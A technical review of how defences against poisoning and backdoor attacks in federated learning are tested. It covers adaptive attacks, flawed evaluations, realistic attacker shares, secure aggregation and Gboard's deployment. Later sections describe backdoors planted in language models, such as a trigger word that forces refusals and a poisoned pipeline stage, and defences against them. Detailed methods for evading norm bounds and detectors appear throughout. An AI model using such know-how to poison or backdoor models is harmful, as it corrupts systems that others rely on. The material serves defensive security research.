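*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, which assumes that the attacker knows the system's design. Bagdasaryan and colleagues borrowed the same assumption from cryptography. A defence may still keep a small secret, as encryption does with its key, but the defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and the attacker must not be able to work it out by observing the system.

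A server's aggregation rule and its settings do not meet these conditions. Every client in a round receives the global model, so an attacker who takes part often can watch how the model responds to its updates. To find a fixed norm bound, it could send larger and larger updates until their effect stops growing, although honest updates would make this measurement noisy. If the server makes a random choice afresh in each round, such as how to group the clients, the result is an acceptable secret even though the attacker knows how the server chooses.

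Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Testing a list of attacks cannot prove this, so it gives only an upper limit on robustness, and an untested attack may do more damage than any the testers tried.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Testing improved after Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences against altered inputs in 2018. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 of the recent defences they picked from leading conferences, even though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

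Many of the original papers tested their new defence with an attack adapted to an earlier one, without changing it. Others used an attack loss that measured success poorly, so even a perfect search would have missed damaging inputs. The attacks that worked used known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Most were close to ordinary gradient descent on a better loss.

One of the 13 defences keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can change which values are kept, so the gradient is of little use to the attacker. Krum has the same problem, because its gradient is zero while it selects an honest client's update. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that use only the model's outputs when a loss is hard to differentiate. For Krum, the equivalent is to run the rule on many candidate updates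 and see which ones it selects.

No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in tests of language-model defences. Its attacks bypassed 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers for most of them had reported rates near zero. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence against altered inputs that is scalable, provable and robust in practice. Training on adversarial examples has held up best, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and scales poorly to large models.

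### What fifty federated defence papers tested

*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviews the experiments in 50 papers that propose defences against poisoning. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) extends that review and lists six common weaknesses.

| Weakness | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
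| Conclusions rest mostly or entirely on MNIST | about 30% |
| All clients' data come from the same distribution | about 50% |
| Training converges slowly, with one gradient per client and round | about 40% |
| No test in which the server samples from a very large population | 76% |
| Only simple attacks, such as noise and flipped labels or signs | about 40% |
| No separate results for individual clients | 96% |

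The 2023 review also found that more than 95% of the papers did not test against the strongest attacks (those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and the edge-case backdoor). That figure is a little unfair, since some of the 50 papers are older than these attacks.

Khan and colleagues showed how the choice of dataset affects a result by running the Fang attack against the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. (Elsewhere they report a loss of less than 1% on MNIST.) Tests on MNIST alone would have made the trimmed mean look robust.

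The contrast looks smaller in error rates than in accuracy. The attack raised the error rate on MNIST from 1.3% to 3.3%, a factor of about 2.5, compared with 1.9 on FEMNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10. The damage on MNIST is harder to see in accuracy partly because the model makes so few mistakes without the attack. A test on an easy task should therefore report the error rate as well.

Slow training distorts the result in the other direction. It makes a new defence look more necessary than it is, because the attacker has more rounds to do damage. In the paper that introduced the FedRecover defence, each client sent one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds, and the Fang attack cut the trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues let clients take several steps per round, accuracy reached 98.7% within 50 rounds, and the attack lowered it by only two points.

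The damage an attack does also depends on how researchers divide the dataset among the clients. One common scheme sorts clients into groups and gives everyone in a group similar data, so each honest client has many others like it. Another, based on the Dirichlet distribution, gives every client its own mix of classes. *Decoding FL Defenses* compares the two on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean as the defence. In the most uneven version of each scheme, the Fang attack lowered accuracy from 84% to 75% with groups and from 86% to 59% with individual mixes. The tailored attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr lowered accuracy to 51% with individual mixes.

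### Re-testing FedRecover

FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training. After it identifies the malicious clients, it repeats the training without them. It estimates most of the honest updates from the stored ones so that clients don't have to compute them again. It requests real updates only in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and when an estimate looks abnormal.

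Khan and colleagues could not get the original FedRecover code, so they wrote their own version and checked that it matched the published results on the two easier datasets. On MNIST, their version raised the poisoned model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, compared with 92% for training without the attackers. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy from 64% to 72.7%, compared with 75.2% without the attackers. The repair was less complete on harder data, ending 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. Even with no attack, FedRecover reached 79% instead of 82% on FEMNIST and 61% instead of 66% on CIFAR-10, so part of the loss comes from its estimates.

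These tests assume that the server has found every attacker. Khan and colleagues also tried an imperfect detector on 300 FEMNIST clients, 60 of them malicious. When the detector misclassified 10% of each group, it left six attackers in training and removed 24 honest clients. Accuracy ended at 74%, eight points below the best achievable, even though under 3% of the remaining clients were malicious. When the detector misclassified half of each group, FedRecover gained only two points over the poisoned model. This is weaker evidence about FedRecover, because the malicious share was still 20%.

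The strongest evidence against FedRecover comes from comparing it with the simplest alternative, retraining from scratch. FedRecover did well on FEMNIST, reaching 81% accuracy, when the server requested real updates every third round. That came to about 85 rounds of real updates in total. Ordinary training without the attackers passes 81% in the same number of rounds, so FedRecover saved the clients no work.

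### An attack designed for FLDetector

FLDetector flags clients whose updates differ from its predictions. An attacker who knows the method can make the same predictions. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan and colleagues had malicious clients send the predicted update plus a harmful shift about as large as the detector's usual prediction error.

They tried this on 32 combinations of four datasets, two training algorithms and shares of malicious clients from 5% to 20%. FLDetector missed every malicious client in 20 combinations and caught every one in only two. In some cases it also flagged around half of the honest clients as malicious.

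The adaptive attack does not explain all of this. On FEMNIST, FLDetector also missed every malicious client that merely had noisy images or labels, so a much cruder attacker would have escaped too. The figures also measure only detection. An update can escape a detector because it is harmless, so a test should also report how much the undetected updates reduce accuracy.

Overall accuracy can hide damage as well. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and attacked the trimmed mean again. Overall accuracy under attack was 48%, higher than the 43% they had measured with balanced data, but the average of the ten classes' accuracies was 27%. The class that kept all its images withstood the attack fairly well and dominated the overall figure.

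### Errors that make attacks look stronger

Poor testing can also exaggerate an attack. Dao and colleagues read the published code of several backdoor attacks while building their benchmark, BackFed. They found bugs that inflated the attacks' results, according to the abstract in the programme of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Besides the errors in A3FL and Neurotoxin, they found that the code for an attack called 3DFed miscalculated distances inside DeepSight, one of the defences it was tested against. This made DeepSight much worse at spotting malicious updates. They also found that most attacks add the trigger after the software has normalised the image, although a real attacker can change the image only before any processing.

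Unrealistic assumptions have a similar effect. One attack splits a trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. In the original tests, all these clients took part in the same rounds, and the split trigger was stronger than an undivided one. When Dao and colleagues let the server pick clients at random, the undivided trigger was stronger. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, it worked 58% of the time, compared with 38% for the split trigger.

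Publishing a defence's code lets others find such errors. It also saves them work, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the nine defences in their 2018 study as attacking them.

### A test procedure

The following procedure adapts the advice for altered inputs to federated learning.

1. **Fix the threat model and the defence's settings.** State the attacker's goal, what it can see, its share of all clients and of each round, and how many rounds it takes part in. Choose the defence's settings before the attacks begin and leave them alone when the malicious share changes. Khan and colleagues' trimmed mean discards exactly as many values at each end as there are malicious clients, and Dao and colleagues tell Multi-Krum how many malicious updates each round contains. A real server would have to guess.

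2. **Measure the defence without an attack.** Train with the defence in place and no malicious clients, and record the accuracy. Dao and colleagues also train each defended model for a while before the attack starts, because a defence such as clipping changes how the honest updates develop.

3. **Put the defence inside the attacker's optimisation.** For each candidate update, compute what the server would do with it and how the resulting global model would behave. The attacker can follow the gradient through the rule if there is a useful one, and otherwise has to compare candidates directly. It should judge them by the loss it wants to change, since distance from the honest average is a poor substitute.

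4. **Vary the strength of the attack.** Try several values for the search radius, the final scale of the update, the malicious share and the number of rounds. An attack's default setting is often not its strongest.

5. **Use attacks that fail in different ways.** Include PGD for a backdoor or PGA for an untargeted attack, an attack built for the specific rule, an attack planned over many rounds, and plain data poisoning.

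6. **Report the worst result and its spread over repeated runs.** Give the accuracy without an attack next to it.

*A Little Is Enough* shows why the fourth step matters. Its published formula gives a much smaller shift than its experiments used, and the version in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives an even smaller one. Two papers can therefore report testing against the same attack even though one attacker shifted the weights four times as far as the other.

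*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for such tests, automates part of this step. For two older attacks, it tries a range of scales in every round, runs the server's actual rule on each, and keeps the one that moves the result furthest from the honest average. This avoids weak defaults, but the direction of the attack stays fixed, so the attack adapts only partly to the defence.

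The fifth step includes data poisoning because a real optimiser can miss damaging updates that simple changes to the data would produce. Data poisoning would be unnecessary only if the optimiser were perfect, since a model poisoner can send any update that poisoned data would produce. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes tests of seven aggregation rules in systems that detect anomalies in water supplies. The trimmed mean let through only 34% of the malicious updates, but the model still lost more than five points of recall on the targeted attacks when malicious clients replayed or rearranged data. It lost 1.4 points when they used an optimised change to the data instead.

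### The worst case and its spread

González and colleagues record the highest accuracy the model reaches under each attack and summarise the defence by the lowest of these figures, its worst case. In one of their tests, the trimmed mean did well against the tuned version of *A Little Is Enough* but poorly against two other attacks, a weakness that an average would have hidden. However, the highest accuracy during training does not reflect any damage after the peak, which matters if the server uses the final model.

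Results for backdoors depend just as much on which rounds are measured. Dao and colleagues tested a defence that reverses changes it flags as malicious. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor with a fixed pixel pattern worked 11% of the time on average during the last 30 rounds of the attack, but 100% of the time in some earlier round. A test should report both the average and the peak, because anyone who downloaded the model in that earlier round would have received a working backdoor.

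Results also vary from run to run because the server draws clients at random and each client shuffles its data. For attacks that alter inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the strongest attack separately for each image, because an attacker can try several on the same image. A poisoner has only one training run to attack and must choose its method beforehand, without knowing which clients the server will draw, so it makes sense to average the runs for each attack first and then pick the attack that does the most damage on average.

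Fixing the random seed does not always make a federated experiment repeatable, because simulated clients running in parallel can draw random numbers in a different order each time. *BlazeFL* (2026) compares ten runs in Flower, a popular simulator, with ten in its own software, which gives each client a separate stream of random numbers. The global models differed between runs in Flower but were identical in BlazeFL. Exact repetition helps testers find bugs, but they still need runs with different seeds to measure how much the results vary.

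### Checks on the attack

When an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be faulty. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks that help to tell these apart, and most of them can be adapted to poisoning attacks.

A larger budget should never weaken the best attack, because an attacker who may send longer updates can still send short ones, and an attacker with more clients can let the extra ones behave honestly. PGD often does worse against Krum when its search radius grows, so the tester has to try smaller radii as well and keep the best result. The defence's settings must also stay fixed when budgets are compared, because a trimmed mean that discards more values as the malicious share rises is a different defence at each share.

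An unlimited attack should succeed. Under plain averaging with no norm bound, a single client can set the global model to anything, so if the model stays accurate, that suggests a mistake in the attack. Under median aggregation, attackers should be able to control the global model once they are a majority of the clients.

The attack also has to work when there is no defence. In the tests by Dao and colleagues on handwritten characters, the split trigger worked 0.2% of the time under both a norm bound and plain averaging, so the low figure is no evidence that the norm bound stopped the attack.

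If doubling the number of gradient steps changes the result much, the search has not finished. Gradient steps should also do more damage than random updates of the same length. If they do not, the gradient is probably misleading. For poisoning, this comparison is reliable only within a single round. PoisonedFL showed that over many rounds, a random direction that never changes can do more damage than good gradients that point in a new direction each round.

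Testers can try a new attack on a problem with a known answer, such as the linear case under a norm bound, where PGD should find the optimal update. Carlini and colleagues recommend running a new attack against defences that others have already broken. They warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list.

### A norm bound as an example

Suppose a server trains a digit classifier with 30 clients per round and clips each update to 1.5 times the median update length in that round, the rule that Lycklama and colleagues recommend. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor and controls one, two or eight clients in every round. It knows the rule and sees the global model but not the honest updates. It can estimate the median length by training honestly on its own data. If its estimate is too high, the server shortens its update.

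An attacker who knows the rule can try to raise the bound, which ordinary PGD would not do. If all eight malicious clients send very long updates, the median of the 30 lengths falls between the 15th and 16th shortest of the 22 honest ones. Suppose honest lengths are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. Without an attack, the median is about 0.5 and the bound 0.75, but eight attackers raise the median to about 0.6 and the bound to 0.91. If the server clips long updates instead of rejecting them, the attackers' updates still count, and each has about a fifth more influence. A single attacker raises the bound by only about 2%.

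The attacker then includes averaging and clipping in its search. If m malicious clients send the same update Δ and the honest updates add up to H, the next global model is

wₜ + (H + m · clip(Δ)) / 30,

where clip(Δ) is the update after the server has shortened it. The attacker chooses Δ to lower its own loss at that point. It can set H to zero, as Sun and colleagues did, or estimate it from its own clients, and a thorough test tries both.

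The boost factor must decrease as the number of malicious clients, m, increases. A single client must multiply its update by 30 to cancel the averaging, but if eight clients attack together, each needs a factor of only 30/8, or 3.75. Their search radius is then eight times as large, 8τ/30 instead of τ/30. If a tester leaves the factor at 30 for all eight, the global model moves eight times as far as the attacker planned. The attack may fail for that reason alone, and the tester would wrongly credit the defence.

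Testing five attacks with three shares of malicious clients, three update lengths, and both common and rare targets gives 90 combinations. Running each with five seeds would take 450 training runs. Running each combination once and then repeating the worst few with new seeds takes fewer runs. The report should use only the new runs, because the worst result among 90 single runs is partly due to luck.

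Dao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 show how much the conclusion depends on the fifth step. Their server used the same kind of norm bound throughout. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which each backdoor worked, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack except in the one-round case.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Norm bound |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted update, one round | 99 | 0 |
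| Split trigger, many rounds | 38 | 10 |
| Fixed pattern, many rounds | 58 | 49 |
| Edge-case images, many rounds | 47 | 47 |
| A3FL, optimised trigger | 97 | 90 |
| IBA, optimised trigger | 100 | 100 |

A paper would report complete protection if it tested only the boosted update, and none if it tested only IBA. The table includes neither PGD nor the attack that raises the bound, so the results in the four middle rows could be worse against an attacker who adapts to clipping.

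The last two rows need one more control, because an optimised trigger can fool even an unpoisoned model. Testers should also try the trigger on a model trained only by honest clients and report the result beside the others.

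## What the attacks achieve under the conditions of deployed systems

In a system that trains on hundreds of millions of phones, even the weakest attacker in the last example, who controls one of the 30 clients in each round, would need to control millions of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that real attackers would control far fewer, and that simple defences are then enough to stop untargeted attacks. Their argument is strongest for very large systems and weaker for small ones and for backdoors, which the study did not test.

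### How many clients an attacker can control

Earlier work on untargeted attacks usually assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control 250 million Android phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.01% realistic for model poisoning, which would be 100,000 phones out of a billion. For data poisoning, which does not require breaking into a phone's software, they allow 0.1%, or a million phones.

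These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop, and rest mostly on cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into their software, or rent access to phones that someone else has already infected. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone who controlled that many phones could earn more by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker might reach more than 10% of clients, but would probably control the server too and so have no need to poison the model.

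Random selection weakens the attacker further. If a share s of all clients is malicious and the server draws n of them, the chance that a round contains at least one malicious client is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

The table shows this calculation for the 50 clients per round in some of the paper's tests and for the 6,500 that Google uses for Gboard.

| Malicious share of all clients | Chance of any in a round of 50 | Chance of any in a round of 6,500 | Average number in a round of 6,500 |
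|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 48% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | over 99% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 39.5% | almost 100% | 65 |
| 10% | 99.5% | almost 100% | 650 |

A larger round is more likely to include a malicious client, but each client's update has less weight in the average. If a share s of clients is malicious, a round of n clients contains s · n of them on average. Under a norm bound τ, each can move the global model by at most τ/n, so together they can move it by s · τ, whatever the size of the round. Over T rounds they can move it by at most T · s · τ on average, and they reach that limit only if all their updates point the same way. At a share of 0.01%, 500 rounds allow a total of 0.05τ. At 20%, 1,000 rounds allow 200τ, which is 4,000 times as far.

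### Accuracy at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested label flipping alongside PGA and earlier attacks. In these tests, no attack with a realistic share of compromised clients lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point when the server used a norm bound, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

They also ran the strongest model poisoning attack against each rule for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients malicious. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and the norm bound lost less than 5%. By the formula above, this attacker could move the model by 5τ, a hundred times as far as in 500 rounds at 0.01%. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean had some advantage, because the paper set both to match the number of malicious clients.

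More surprisingly, the paper claims that plain averaging also resists the attacks, but it gives two conflicting sets of figures for FEMNIST. In the introduction, model poisoning at 0.01% lowers accuracy by 10 points, from 83.4% to 73.4%, and data poisoning at 0.1% lowers it by 2 points. In the results section, model poisoning lowers accuracy by about 2 points and data poisoning by 5, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. Even which attack is worse differs between the two sections. For model poisoning on the other datasets, the introduction gives losses of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on Purchase, and a 9-point loss is hard to describe as high robustness. Those two results also cannot come from a fixed group of compromised devices, since 0.01% of CIFAR-10's 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

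The paper's use of the model's best accuracy during training matters even more for plain averaging. On FEMNIST the server makes 25,000 selections over 500 rounds, so if 0.01% of clients are malicious, it picks at least one of them in about 92% of runs. One malicious client is enough to ruin an undefended model, so most runs would end with a useless model, and the small reported loss in accuracy reflects how good the model was before that happened. An operator who noticed could go back to an earlier copy, but the server would pick a malicious client again every 200 rounds on average. A norm bound prevents this and takes almost no computation, so the small reported loss is a poor reason to go without one.

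Data poisoning was weaker, and its strength depended on how much mislabelled data each malicious client could train on. Shejwalkar and colleagues got the largest losses by giving each malicious client up to 50,000 examples, although an honest CIFAR-10 client had about 50. Data poisoning had almost no effect on the robust rules when each malicious client had at most 100 times as much data as an honest one. The researchers therefore suggest limiting how much data a client may use, although a client that controls its own software could ignore the limit.

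The paper treats federated learning between organisations, such as banks or hospitals, as a separate case. These systems have at most about a hundred clients, and all of them take part in every round. Mislabelled data from a small share of the organisations' customers had no effect, even under plain averaging. The paper does not test model poisoning in this setting, on the grounds that a lasting break-in at a professionally run organisation is unlikely. If one did happen, random client selection would offer no protection, and one compromised client out of 50 would make up 2% of every round.

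### Small populations and fake clients

Two of the same researchers later qualified the argument. With Khan and colleagues, they wrote in 2023 that very large systems such as Gboard and Siri are hard to poison because of the cost, but that attackers can effectively poison the many small and medium-sized systems built with common software libraries. For example, they wrote, attackers could tamper with the network connection between clients and server instead of breaking into each device.

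Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google trains a separate Gboard model for each language and region, on populations they estimate at 0.8 to 16.6 million devices, far fewer than Gboard's total of a billion phones. In the smallest population, 0.01% is 80 phones, which would cost $2,000 at $25 each, and 1% is 8,000 phones, which would cost $200,000. The engineering and the evasion of security checks would cost extra, but many attackers could afford the hardware to target a small language.

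The sampling formula also assumes that every client is equally likely to take part. In Google's older system, phones that were available more often, or at unpopular hours, had a better chance of selection. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days. An attacker who kept their phones plugged in and connected all day could therefore have contributed a larger share of the training updates than their share of the devices.

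Fake clients, which PoisonedFL uses, could be cheaper still, because the attacker needs no phones if it can register software that imitates them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake clients out, and argue that an operator who cannot do so should fix that before using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but the low share of malicious clients then depends on a separate security system. They cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows that a company can catch fakes on a large scale and that people try to create them on that scale.

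### Backdoors at the same shares

All of these accuracy results are for untargeted attacks. According to the paper's appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, but it does not affect overall accuracy even without a defence. Eight of about 80,000 clients, also 0.01%, planted a word-prediction backdoor by model replacement, but the server had no norm bound.

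Evidence from centralised training also suggests that backdoors need little influence over the training process. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which poisoned text made up 0.01% to 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data, and the harmful behaviour survived later safety training. A share of the text is comparable to a share of the clients in federated learning if clients hold similar amounts of data.

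*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* re-tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. The server drew 10 of 100 clients at random, phones differed in speed and connection, and the attackers could not boost their updates. The results became much less uniform. On the Texas100 hospital records, the edge-case attack still worked consistently, while model replacement, Neurotoxin and the split trigger did much worse. Several attacks remained strong on photographs, film reviews and news articles. On Purchase, the split trigger worked well at one proportion of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed, so an operator would have noticed.

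These tests used plain averaging and malicious shares of 1% to 10%, at least a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. The paper also overstates how much random selection hinders an attacker. It calculates a 0.001% chance that an attack lasts for five consecutive rounds, but this is the chance that the server selects one particular client in all five. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has about a 13% chance of having at least one selected in each of the five rounds.

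### Forecasting attackers and measuring defences

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing forecasts of how many clients attackers will manage to control, such as 0.01%, with tests of how many malicious clients a defence can withstand, such as those at 20%. Mouri and colleagues conclude from their XFED attack that federated systems are much less secure than people believed, but they gave the attacker 20% of the clients in their main tests, so their results are weak evidence about the risk to a keyboard app with a billion users.

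Tests with 0.01% attackers have the opposite weakness. With 50 clients per round, 199 out of 200 rounds contain no attacker, so almost any defence will appear to work, and the tests cannot show which one is better. They also become outdated if someone finds a cheaper way to create clients. An operator needs to forecast the share of attackers among its own clients and measure the share at which its defence fails. The forecast needs to be well below the point of failure.

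### Secure aggregation

An operator can only use defences that work with what its server can see. Individual updates can reveal clients' private data, which researchers have reconstructed from gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold the values 2 and 3 and agree on 50, they send 52 and −47. Neither number alone reveals the client's value, but the two still add up to 5.

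This rules out most of the defences discussed so far, because they compare clients' updates with one another. General cryptographic methods can make such comparisons on hidden inputs, but Lycklama and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive for this purpose. A norm bound is easier to enforce, because the server only has to check each update separately.

Enforcing a norm bound under secure aggregation requires a check that works on encrypted updates. Without one, a malicious client can claim to have shortened its update and then send one a thousand times too long, and the server sees only an unusual total. Secure aggregation in its basic form therefore allows the single-round model replacement that a norm bound is meant to stop.

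### How RoFL proves a norm bound

The RoFL system adds a proof to each encrypted update. The client first sends a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. RoFL's commitments can be added together without being opened, so they work with secure aggregation.

The client then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server check a statement about the hidden numbers without seeing them. To limit the size of individual weights, the client proves that each committed number lies in an allowed range. To limit the Euclidean length, it proves that the squares of the numbers add up to no more than the square of the bound. The server rejects an update whose proof fails.

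The overhead grows with the size of the model, because the client must commit to every weight and prove something about it. Lycklama and colleagues use Bulletproofs, a type of proof whose length grows only logarithmically with the number of range checks, and the server can verify many at once. But the total size of the commitments grows in proportion to the number of weights, and each commitment typically takes at least 32 bytes, compared with four for an ordinary weight. For the smallest Gboard models, with 2.4 million weights, this would raise a phone's upload from about 10 MB to at least 77 MB, or from ten seconds to more than a minute at 1 MB per second. RoFL changes the training itself to reduce the number of checks, and Lycklama and colleagues report that it scales to the model sizes used in real deployments.

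RoFL enforces the same bound as a server that can see the updates, so it has the same weakness against backdoors on rare inputs.

### What deployed systems enforce

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 software platforms, nine of them from companies, and only three offer robust aggregation as well as averaging. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the simulator Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan. Five of the nine company platforms lack secure aggregation, so their operators could have the server inspect updates. The list covers what the software provides, and operators may add their own defences or leave the built-in ones off.

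Gboard is the best-documented deployment. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* reports that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data now use federated learning with differential privacy. The system that Xu and colleagues describe clipped each update and added noise to the total. They set the clipping length to 5 for British English.

They chose that value with a method that does not require the server to see any update. Each phone reports one bit indicating whether its update was shorter than the current limit. The server lowers the limit if more than half were shorter and raises it otherwise, so the limit moves towards the median length. Changing the limit during training was riskier than keeping it fixed. A German model trained this way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds, and a fixed limit generally worked as well or slightly better.

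Google introduced clipping and noise for privacy, and they only partly protect against poisoning. In the published algorithm, the phone clips its own update, so an attacker who controls the phone's software could skip this step unless the server also checks the update's length. Two of the more than twenty models also used secure aggregation, which prevents the server from checking this. Secure aggregation restricts values to a fixed range, but the range must be wide enough for the sum of all clients' updates, so one client can send a value as large as the whole sum.

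The noise in the British English model had a standard deviation of seven times the clipping length in any one direction, which easily hides one client's contribution. But attackers who controlled 0.01% of the clients would send about 1,950 updates over 3,000 rounds, and these could add up to 1,950 clipping lengths if they all pointed the same way. Even if the noise were independent in every round, the standard deviation of its sum would be only about 7 × √3,000, or 383 clipping lengths.

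Daly and colleagues describe a new system, already in production, that changes what a malicious client can do. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, instead of computing updates themselves. Secure hardware on Google's servers then decrypts the data and trains the model. The hardware runs only programs that Google has published in advance, and Google's staff cannot read the data.

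Clients in this system cannot send updates they have made themselves, so they can no longer carry out model poisoning, including PGD on the update. An attacker can still upload harmful text, but must choose it before training begins, without seeing how the model changes from round to round, though it could optimise the text against the model already on the phone. Clipping now runs in server code that a phone cannot alter. The program can also examine individual contributions inside the secure hardware, so it could in principle run a filter that secure aggregation would have ruled out.

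Participation is also more even. The Japanese model used all 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days. In a test with an English model, no device took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight times in the older system. This prevents an attacker from gaining extra influence by keeping its phones always available. Daly and colleagues measured privacy, coverage and typing quality, but not resistance to poisoning. They also note that current secure hardware has known limitations in its security. The largest model they had trained this way had 10 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot.

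### Language models trained by several organisations

Federated training of large language models mostly involves a few organisations with large computers. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) lists fine-tuning across four US government supercomputers and cites a June 2026 talk on training a language model across the country's nuclear security laboratories. If one of four participants is compromised, the malicious share is 25%, so the high shares in older tests are no longer absurd, even if such a break-in is unlikely.

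Participants usually exchange adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) finds that this kind of training is highly vulnerable to malicious clients and that traditional statistical defences fail on LoRA updates. It proposes a classifier to recognise malicious adapters, but the classifier transfers poorly between base models and may become less reliable as training continues.

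The most detailed measurements come from *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, 16 participants trained without a central server, each exchanging adapters with three neighbours. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B. One participant added the word "BadMagic" to 15% or 30% of its training instructions and replaced their answers with a refusal, so that the model would refuse any request containing that word.

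The attacker was one of 16 participants, but each neighbour averaged only four adapters, including its own, so the attacker supplied a quarter of the average in every round. After 24 rounds, the backdoor worked on 48% to 63% of requests at the attacker's neighbours, depending on the model and dataset. At the worst-hit participant it reached 78%, compared with a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker. The backdoor was almost undetectable for about the first ten rounds, so a short test would have missed it. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 29 points over three runs. The attacker used only ordinary training on poisoned data, without PGD or boosting.

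Their defence, CHORUS, tests how an adapter behaves instead of comparing its weights with those of other adapters. Each receiver shows the adapter an example of a refusal and counts how often it copies the example, because backdoored adapters copy refusals more readily. The receivers then vote. In a second test, they collect refusal sentences the adapter produces and check whether showing it one of these sentences makes it more likely to produce that sentence. Showing the sentence makes little difference if the adapter has memorised it.

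CHORUS caught every malicious adapter in the main tests and cut the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.2%, while rejecting at most 4.7% of honest adapters. An existing defence that compares the signs and directions of updates rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of malicious ones. CHORUS made training three to four times slower, and it needs an honest majority among each participant's neighbours. It tests specifically for refusals, so detecting a backdoor that made the model write faulty code, for example, would need a different test.

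In pipeline training, each participant holds only some of the model's layers, which gives an attacker different opportunities. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who controls one of the middle stages but has no access to the dataset or the rest of the model. After the attack, a trigger word reduced the share of aligned responses from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still succeeded in 60% of cases after further safety training.

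*Hail to the Thief* (2025) attacks a form of reinforcement learning in which participants share only the text their models generate, and each trains its own model on everyone's text. A malicious participant poisons the others' models by writing harmful completions. A norm bound does not apply here because participants do not share model updates.
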